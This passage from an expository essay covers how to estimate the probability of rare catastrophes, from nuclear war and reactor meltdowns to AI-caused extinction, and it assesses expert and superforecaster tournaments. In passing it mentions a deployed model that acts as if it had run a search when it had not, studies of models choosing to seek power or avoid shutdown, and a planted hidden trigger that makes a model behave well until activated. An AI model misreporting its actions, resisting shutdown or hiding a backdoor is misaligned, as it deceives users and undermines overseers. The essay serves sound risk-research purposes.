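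The team's largest forecasting error was for a known fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service. The 3/n bound doesn't account for such differences, because it holds only if the probability of failure is the same in the test and afterwards. That is doubtful for any AI system that becomes more capable, and for nuclear war, because the number of nuclear powers and the relations between them keep changing.

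### Which past cases to count

An upper bound is not enough for someone who needs a single figure. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule that supplies one. If we begin by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then see s failures in n trials, the probability that the next trial fails is:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule to methods for developing software. If all ten products developed with a method have been successful, the chance that the next one will be unsuccessful is still one in twelve, or about 8%.

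Laplace's rule, applied to the eighty years from 1946 to 2025, gives a 1/82 chance (about 1.2%) of a nuclear attack in the following year. But the answer depends on which years we choose to count.

| Years counted | Years with a nuclear attack | Estimate for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–2025 | 0 of 80 | 1.2% |
| 1945–2025, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 1 of 81 | 2.4% |
| 1992–2025, since the end of the Soviet Union | 0 of 34 | 2.8% |
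| All recorded history, taken as 5,000 years | 1 of 5,000 | 0.04% |

The highest estimate is about seventy times the lowest. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: the frequency depends on which set of past cases, or reference class, someone takes it from. Recorded history is a bad choice because nobody could have started a nuclear war in the Middle Ages. The other three are harder to choose between. The years since 1992 may resemble the present more closely than the Cold War does. But leaving out the Cold War more than doubles the estimate, even though nobody launched a nuclear attack during it, because Laplace's rule starts at 50% and a shorter record lowers the estimate less.

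The choice of starting date matters even more for human extinction. The rule gives an annual probability of 1.2% if we count from 1946, and about one in 300,000 if we count from when our species appeared. The longer record is more relevant to the risk from volcanoes, which have existed throughout that time, and the shorter one is more relevant to the risk from nuclear weapons.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says the problem is a matter of degree. Insurers who predict car accidents from different sets of past drivers might get estimates that differ by 20%, which is close enough for selling insurance. People looking for a base rate for extinction caused by AI have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. The essay rejects all three because none bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent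 AI or lose control of it.

That is a good reason not to take a percentage from any of these classes, though the essay allows that past disasters and inventions can still offer qualitative lessons. As in Norton's example of wax and bismuth, some fact must connect the members of a reference class to the new case. Drivers in one city share roads, weather and traffic laws, but nobody has identified a comparable link between the dodo's extinction and the behaviour of a superintelligent machine.

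### Building a rare failure from common ones

Engineers can sometimes avoid the search for a reference class by splitting the disaster into parts. In a fault tree, they start with the disaster and work backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it, many of which are common enough to have known rates. They add the probabilities (if these are small) when any one of several failures is enough, and multiply them when all the failures have to happen together. If a cooling pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and so does its backup, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts.

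The best-known study of this kind is the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the government. No large American power reactor had melted down, so the record alone could give only a loose upper bound on the rate of meltdowns. Rasmussen's team combined the failure rates of valves, pumps, pipes and operators to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

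Four years later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Chernobyl disaster followed in 1986, and in 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan. By then the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years and had three core melt accidents, counting Fukushima as one. At the study's rate, we would expect about 0.7 in that time, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%.

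This comparison is not quite fair, because the study covered American reactors of the 1970s and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Large commercial reactors in the United States have run for more than 4,000 years in total with one such accident. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was roughly one in five, so the American record does not discredit the estimate. The worldwide record suggests that the estimate was too low for reactors in general. The study was more successful at identifying which accidents to worry about. It gave more weight to small leaks and human error than to the huge pipe break that most engineers then feared, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve that the operators misunderstood.

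Multiplying probabilities can greatly understate the risk when failures are not independent. Suppose one in ten of the pump failures has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a flood or a mistake by a worker who maintains both pumps. Both pumps then fail about once in 900 attempts instead of once in 10,000. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators needed to run the cooling systems after the earthquake cut off outside power.

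Software engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program and used the majority output, hoping that the versions would fail independently. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

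Engineers also cannot establish independence by watching for joint failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could run the system for a hundred years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude it was about a thousand times safer than it was.

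A fault tree also leaves out any failure that the analysts did not think of, as the designers of Castle Bravo left out a reaction. For these reasons, some regulators will not accept a calculated failure rate below a set limit. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its designers had calculated. Plants therefore needed separate safety systems as well.

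### Extrapolating from the worst cases so far

We can also learn more from a record without a catastrophe by looking at how bad its worst events were. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hit the Earth, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts. Impacts become rarer in a regular way as their energy rises, so astronomers can extend the pattern to estimate how often larger ones occur.

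Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate the risk of events larger than any on record. The Dutch use it to plan their dykes. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that it is especially important for disasters such as pandemics, in which a few huge events cause most of the harm. For one distribution of this type, it would take about 100 trillion observations to estimate the average as reliably as thirty observations would for a bell curve. An average taken over many small outbreaks is therefore almost useless for predicting the next large one. But the largest events may still follow a stable pattern that researchers can estimate.

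Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict failures that would appear only after release, when a model answers billions of requests. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and every request has some probability p of producing a harmful answer, however small. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities directly, which gave them something to extrapolate from even when a test produced no harmful answers.

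The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They plotted the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. In theory, these points should lie close to a straight line, so the researchers extended the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

Suppose the worst request in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of about 10%. The method would then forecast that requests with an appreciable chance of producing the harmful answer will turn up after release, even though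 the test contained none.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the worst cases. This matters because a forecast that is too low makes developers overconfident.

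The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many sets of instructions. Here the forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by only 5 percentage points on average. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently in a real situation than in a quiz.

Their method assumes that the test contains the same kinds of requests, in the same proportions, as the model will receive after release. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when a rare kind of request is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 million can make a model misbehave. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of them, while 10 billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test then describes only the ordinary prompts.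 When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real messages marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried. They suggest training models so that the models' worst behaviour follows the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14 to 60.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues found a way to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal workings so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also showed that testing each request only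 once can be misleading. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

Extrapolation is most convincing when the large event is a bigger version of the small ones, as with asteroids. A harmful answer to the 90,000th request is the same sort of event as a nearly harmful answer to the 900th, but an AI seizing power might not be the same sort of event as smaller failures. If a model behaved well until it had a real opportunity to seize power, or until it met a hidden trigger like the one Betley's group planted, extrapolating from its scores on ordinary requests would not predict what it did next.

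### Near misses

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

People can read a near miss in opposite ways. Before 1979 somebody could have said that Davis-Besse showed how well the safeguards worked, since nothing terrible had happened. Somebody else could have said that it showed how easily a meltdown could begin. Both have a point, because the rate of catastrophes is a product of two quantities:

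catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Each new near miss that ends safely is a reason to raise the estimated rate of near misses and to lower the estimated chance that one leads to war. Suppose that historians find five nuclear near misses in eighty years. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one leads to war is 1/7, so the yearly risk is 5/80 × 1/7, or about 0.9%. If the historians find twenty near misses instead, the yearly risk is 20/80 × 1/22, or about 1.1%, which is only slightly higher even though there were four times as many near misses.

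Investigators learn more from the details of near misses than from their number. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Suppose interviews showed that one in three officers in his position would have reported a real attack, and that one in ten such reports would have led to a launch. The chance of war that night would then have been about one in thirty. If studies of the other near misses gave similar figures, twenty of them in eighty years would imply a yearly risk of about 0.8%, an estimate based on evidence about officers and procedures instead of on Laplace's rule. If the chance of war was closer to one in three each time, the estimate would be ten times as high. But the chance of getting through all twenty without a war would then be only about one in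 3,300, which is a strong reason to doubt the figure of one in three.

A near miss is also a chance to prevent the next one. After Davis-Besse, engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos warning that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

### What survivors can infer from having survived

Everyone who examines the record of past catastrophes belongs to a species that survived them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic shadow* that people who estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by counting past events will therefore systematically underestimate the risk from the deadliest ones. This bias is an observation selection effect.

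Their toy model concerns one possible catastrophe in the past. Let P be the probability that it happened, and Q the probability that observers would exist today if it did. Histories with the catastrophe and with observers have a total probability of PQ. Histories without the catastrophe have a probability of 1 − P, and the model assumes that all of them contain observers. The probability that the catastrophe happened, given that observers exist, is therefore:

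PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe, P, is 0.5, the probability that observers survive it, Q, is 0.1, and there are 1,000 planets like ours. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets, and observers survive on 50 of them. Observers also exist on the 500 planets it missed, so 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or about 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. If the inhabitants took that frequency as the risk, they would estimate it at 9% when it was 50%.

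The bias grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If Q is 0.01, the survivors' figure falls to about 1%, and if Q is zero, nobody finds such a catastrophe in their past, however common it is. For less deadly events, the bias nearly disappears. If a nuclear war would leave survivors nine times out of ten, the formula gives 47%, close to the true 50%. The record of no nuclear war since 1945 is therefore mostly free of this bias, though it is short.

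Researchers can avoid the bias by studying places on which their own existence does not depend. For example, they can count craters on the Moon, because impacts there did not threaten life on Earth. The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider uses white dwarfs in the same way, since people would still be here if black holes had destroyed those stars.

The Earth has survived for about 4.5 billion years, but this doesn't show that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare, because observers can only live on a planet that has survived long enough to produce them. The formula 3/n therefore can't be used to turn the Earth's age into an upper bound of about one catastrophe in 1.5 billion years. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom instead considered when the Earth formed compared with other habitable planets. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, few late-forming planets would last long enough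 for observers to evolve, so most observers would find themselves on planets that had formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such natural catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years.

That limit corresponds to a risk of less than one in ten million per century. It depends on astronomers' estimates of when habitable planets formed and on treating humans as typical observers. It covers catastrophes that would sterilise or destroy a planet, not every disaster that could kill all humans. It also doesn't cover new technologies, except where the same process already occurs in nature, as when cosmic rays cause collisions like those in particle colliders.

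Some philosophers deny that survivors should correct for selection. In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen shoots at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival still needs an explanation, and it is strong evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. These critics argue that, in the same way, the fact that humans exist and find no catastrophe in their past is evidence that catastrophes are rare.

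The disagreement is about what to count as evidence. Suppose that P, the probability of a catastrophe, is either 10% or 90%, that the two values are equally likely at first, and that Q, the probability that observers exist after a catastrophe, is 0.1. The critics ask how probable it is that no catastrophe occurred, which is 90% if P is low and 10% if P is high. This likelihood ratio of nine to one makes them 90% confident that the risk was low. Those who correct for selection take the existence of observers as given and ask how probable it is that those observers find no catastrophe in their past. That probability is about 99% if P is low and 53% if P is high, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.9 to one, and they become about 65% confident that the risk was low. If Q were zero, they would learn nothing from the record, while the critics would still have a ratio of nine to one.

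Defenders of the correction reply that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have worked out in advance how likely he was to survive, but no human was around to do this before the asteroids of the distant past. They prefer to compare us to someone who catches only large fish with a wide-meshed net and should not conclude from this that the lake contains no small ones.

Other philosophers reach the critics' answer by a different argument. They hold that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist, a principle called the self-indication assumption. In this example, it makes the low-risk theory more probable before anyone looks at the record, and the likelihood ratio is again nine to one. An objection to the principle is that it also raises the probability of any theory on which the universe contains enormous numbers of observers, whether or not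 there is other evidence for that theory.

The firing squad seems the better comparison for dangers that people have created. Many people alive in 1945 wondered whether they would live to see the end of the century, and those who did learned something about the risk, but from only a few decades of evidence. Even with no correction for selection, eighty years without a catastrophe is compatible with a yearly risk of 3%.

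## What expert forecasts are worth

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10%. The writer James Fodor puts the chance that it will cause human extinction by then at 0.0005%. Rose Hadshar lists both figures in a review of AI forecasts written with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. Ord and Fodor define the outcome differently, but that is unlikely to explain why Ord's figure is 20,000 times Fodor's.

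A stated probability shows what the forecaster thinks, or at least what the forecaster is willing to publish. It is evidence about an event only if the forecaster would probably have given a different number if the event had been more or less likely. Weather forecasters meet this condition, since it rains far more often after they say 90% than after they say 10%. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way, so we have to look at how forecasters arrived at their numbers and how well they have predicted other things.

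### How the published numbers were made

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They compared ten methods of producing such claims and rated each on four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility (how easily a small research group can use it) and utility (how much it helps people who make or explain policy). These are five of the ten:

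| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely theoretical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

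The best-known theoretical argument, the doomsday argument, uses no information about any particular danger. In one version, we assume that we live at a random point in human history, so there is a 2.5% chance that we live in its last 2.5%. If humans have existed for 200,000 years and we are not in the last 2.5%, at least 200,000 × 2.5/97.5 years remain, or about 5,100. Others have used similar arguments to reach a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues think such arguments can at most help someone choose a prior.

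About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion. Some authors gave a figure without clear reasoning. Martin Hellman, who estimated the risk of nuclear war, openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist". An author who wanted to alarm people could instead select evidence that raised the estimate, and readers would see only the final number.

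Experts' answers also depend on how the question is asked. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. He then asked them for a basic reason why it was impossible and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Only one still insisted that it was impossible, and the group reached reasonable agreement. They still would not let him quote them, because they feared for their reputations. A survey that stopped at their first answers would have recorded a consensus that the risk was zero.

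Pooling opinions can cancel out individual errors, but not errors that everyone shares. The result can also depend on whether the estimates are pooled before or after they are multiplied. For example, three experts might each estimate the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and the chance that it would then kill everyone. Suppose the first says 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. The median answers are 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, and the median of those is 9%.

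Beard and colleagues favor more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they read an anonymous summary of one another's answers and reasons.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the review in 2020, and the institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises his three main points. First, the methods rated as giving better results were also rated as harder to use. Second, the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event would be as well as how likely it is. If a nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening and a 5% chance of ending civilisation if it does, the risk is 0.5%. Estimating the second figure requires studying how survivors would cope rather than missiles and governments. Third, a number matters only when it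 could change a decision. For example, an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When Beard and colleagues published their review, no superforecaster had tried to predict human extinction. Superforecasters are people who did consistently well in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team recruited and trained thousands of volunteers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then joined mixed teams to argue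 and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
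| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

These forecasts illustrate Baum's point about severity. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

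Forecasts differed widely within each group, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

Four months of argument did little to close the gap, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence supporting what they already believed because the results were unlikely to embarrass them within the next few decades. In support of this, the researchers found that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone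 else was.

Participants gave more ordinary reasons for the lack of agreement. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that most of his teammates were anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The lack of agreement may therefore reflect the online comment format as much as the arguments.

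The estimates also seem to reflect more than evidence about each danger. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens too. They might have had a good reason, such as a belief that civilisation recovers badly from any shock, but a gloomy temperament would produce the same pattern.

The value of these forecasts also depends on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which extinction risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If people become experts on a danger because they already fear it, their fear is weak evidence that the danger is real, since they would be afraid either way. Selection can also keep skeptics out, because researchers who think a danger is absurd are less likely to spend four months discussing it.

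The organisers also surveyed the public, and people who gave their answers as odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages put the risk of extinction about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff thought the format would sway the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a thousandth of that effect would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

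### What the first scores showed

The organisers have since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this result a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. On this question and three others about AI test scores, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

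The four results are not independent, because one general advance in language models could produce all four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one. The results also concern how capable AI would become, and a forecaster can be right about that but wrong about whether AI will kill people.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. By 2024 direct air capture was removing 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, while the median forecast had been 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

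But neither group's individual forecasters beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The first rule would also put the chance of human extinction at zero, and if that forecast were wrong, no one would be alive to find out.

The organisers found no relationship between how accurate forecasters were in the short range and how worried they were about the long run. So neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that the most accurate forecasters agree with them. The result could change, because it is based on only 38 questions over about three years, and many more will resolve in 2030.

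Superforecasters' earlier successes may not extend to very rare events. The intelligence tournaments used events that question-writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, according to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). On more than 400 of these questions, the superforecasting programme's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. But nobody had tested the same methods on very rare events, and Tetlock and colleagues saw good statistical reasons to expect the improvement to shrink towards nothing as events become rarer.

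Suppose a forecaster catches half of all real threats but also raises a false alarm over 16% of the harmless ones. If half of the possible threats are real, about three in four alarms will be correct. If only one in 1,000 is real, about one alarm in 320 will be correct, even though the forecaster is just as skilled.

By 2026, AI programs nearly matched professional forecasters on short-range questions. Both can practice on such questions, because there are many similar past events and the answers soon become known. Neither has had this practice with extinction, and if they agree about it, they may both be repeating what they have read.

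### Scoring people on other people's forecasts

People deciding what to do now can't wait until 2100 to find out who was right. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a way to score forecasts immediately. They divide people with good records into two teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If the other team is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the right answer.

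The method can fail if everyone is lazy. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win money only if their answers match. They would win if they all said zero without thinking, all said 100 million after a quick search, or all said 500 million after serious work. But if Bob and Charlie know that one player always does the work, their best choice is to do it too.

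A forecaster might also ignore something that the other team is unlikely to know, such as an article in an obscure language. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In one experiment, people scored on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers did as well on questions with known answers as people scored against those known answers. Both groups beat a third group that had neither incentive. In a second experiment, highly accurate forecasters estimated the effects of 13 American policies on COVID-19 deaths, though nobody could observe those effects directly.

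The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament scored participants on its long-range questions by how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and in both groups the people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among AI experts overall, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

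Reciprocal scoring can expose carelessness and misjudgments of what other informed people think, but not a mistake that both teams share. If the designers of Castle Bravo had split into two teams, each would probably have predicted the other's estimate very well, and both would have left out lithium-7. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using the method for existential risks, but acknowledges that agreement between teams "is no guarantee of truth".

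### Contradictions and early signs

People can also check whether a set of forecasts is coherent without waiting for the outcomes. For example, someone who thinks a war in Asia is more likely than a war anywhere in the world has made a mistake.

The median estimates of extinction by 2100 from the tournament's superforecasters were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, about 0.012% for pathogens and 0.0043% for natural causes. These add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from all causes was 1%. They may have thought that unlisted causes were as dangerous as the four listed ones combined, or some of them may never have added up their answers. We can't tell which from the medians, because medians need not add up even when each person's answers do.

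Another check uses conditional forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any job a person can) arrives by 2070. Anyone who accepts both figures must put the chance of it arriving by 2070 at 22.5% or less, because a higher chance multiplied by 1% would exceed the overall 0.225%. Someone who thinks it will probably arrive by then has to change one of the figures.

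Checks like these find contradictions and nothing else. Ord's 10% and Fodor's 0.0005% could each belong to a perfectly coherent set of beliefs.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want forecasters to identify early signs of danger. Forecasters state how likely the catastrophe X is if some earlier event A happens and how likely it is if A does not happen. Leaving out a small constant, the proposed measure of a good question is:

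evidence ratio = |average P(X | A) − average P(X | not-A)| / average spread of answers

The spread is the standard deviation of the forecasters' answers in each case. If they give X an average probability of 15% when A happens and 3% when it does not, with a spread of 4 points, the ratio is (15 − 3) / 4 = 3. The question of whether the Red Sox will win the World Series has a ratio close to zero, because the result would not change the forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI.

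A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute applied this idea to a real dispute about AI. Its 22 participants were divided, with one side giving a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the other 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

Such questions make people commit themselves in advance, which was missing from the argument about Yudkowsky and Soares's list of AI misbehaviour. If A happens and somebody refuses to revise their estimate, everyone can see it. But we learn only that A happened, not whether A makes the catastrophe more likely. That claim is itself an untested forecast about the distant future. A high evidence ratio shows that forecasters think a question is informative, but they could all be wrong.

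Conditional forecasts can also mislead people deciding what to do. A forecaster might expect more deaths from a pandemic if the government makes masks compulsory, even if she is sure that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to act when a pandemic is bad. To learn what effect she expects the policy to have, we have to ask her what would happen if the government imposed it immediately, with everything else the same.

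### Whether AI extinction probabilities have any basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard all these probabilities. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction by AI.

The forecaster has no suitable reference class of past cases from which to take a frequency. She could instead deduce the probability from a trusted theory. Sherlock Holmes put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he had worked out what the thief was looking for and where it might be. Asteroid forecasters can rely on physics. AI forecasters have tried assuming that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a brain, but even if this is right, we could not infer from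 it whether people could control the machine.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record can justify trusting someone's judgement even if they cannot explain it. But ordinary scoring barely penalises people for exaggerating the probability of rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the person gave to what happened, and lower scores are better. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, their scores will be close whether or not it happens. They score 0.0002 and almost exactly 0 if it does not, and 1.96 and 2 if it does.

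The logarithmic score, ln f, where f is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, more heavily penalizes people who dismiss something that then happens. Higher scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores −4.6, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores −13.8. If it does not happen, they score −0.01 and almost 0, so exaggerating the risk still lowers a forecaster's score very little.

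Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better by the logarithmic score, and about a trillion by the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

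That conclusion is too strong. Their figures assume that the two people answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Organisers could write that many about plane crashes, earthquakes and disease outbreaks. Such a test would show who exaggerates familiar but rare risks, but further evidence would be needed to link skill at forecasting earthquakes to skill at forecasting superintelligence.

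Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if people use these estimates at all, they should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The later scores give little support for this, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts were less wrong about AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint still holds, because the explanations that participants wrote during the tournament contain a lot of speculation and few quantitative models, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive 0.38% from them rather than 0.04% or 4%.

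Tetlock and colleagues had already answered a similar objection in 2022, from Nassim Taleb and others who called superforecasting a "masquerade" and preferred precautions against the worst cases. They replied that governments cannot afford to prepare for every disaster, and that choosing which to prepare for requires a judgement about which are more likely, even if nobody writes it down. Without such a judgement, they argued, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

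This applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's position too. If a measure costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth, its expected benefit exceeds its cost whenever that risk is above 0.01%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the danger. One reader asked them how they could be confident of that if all the forecasts are so unreliable.

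But a government may have reasons for refusing that do not depend on the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Needing a probability to make a decision is also not evidence for any particular probability. In the example, the government only has to decide whether the risk is above or below 0.01%. An estimate of 1% to 5% is precise enough for that, but a range from one in a million to 1% is not, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

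### Warnings that people heed

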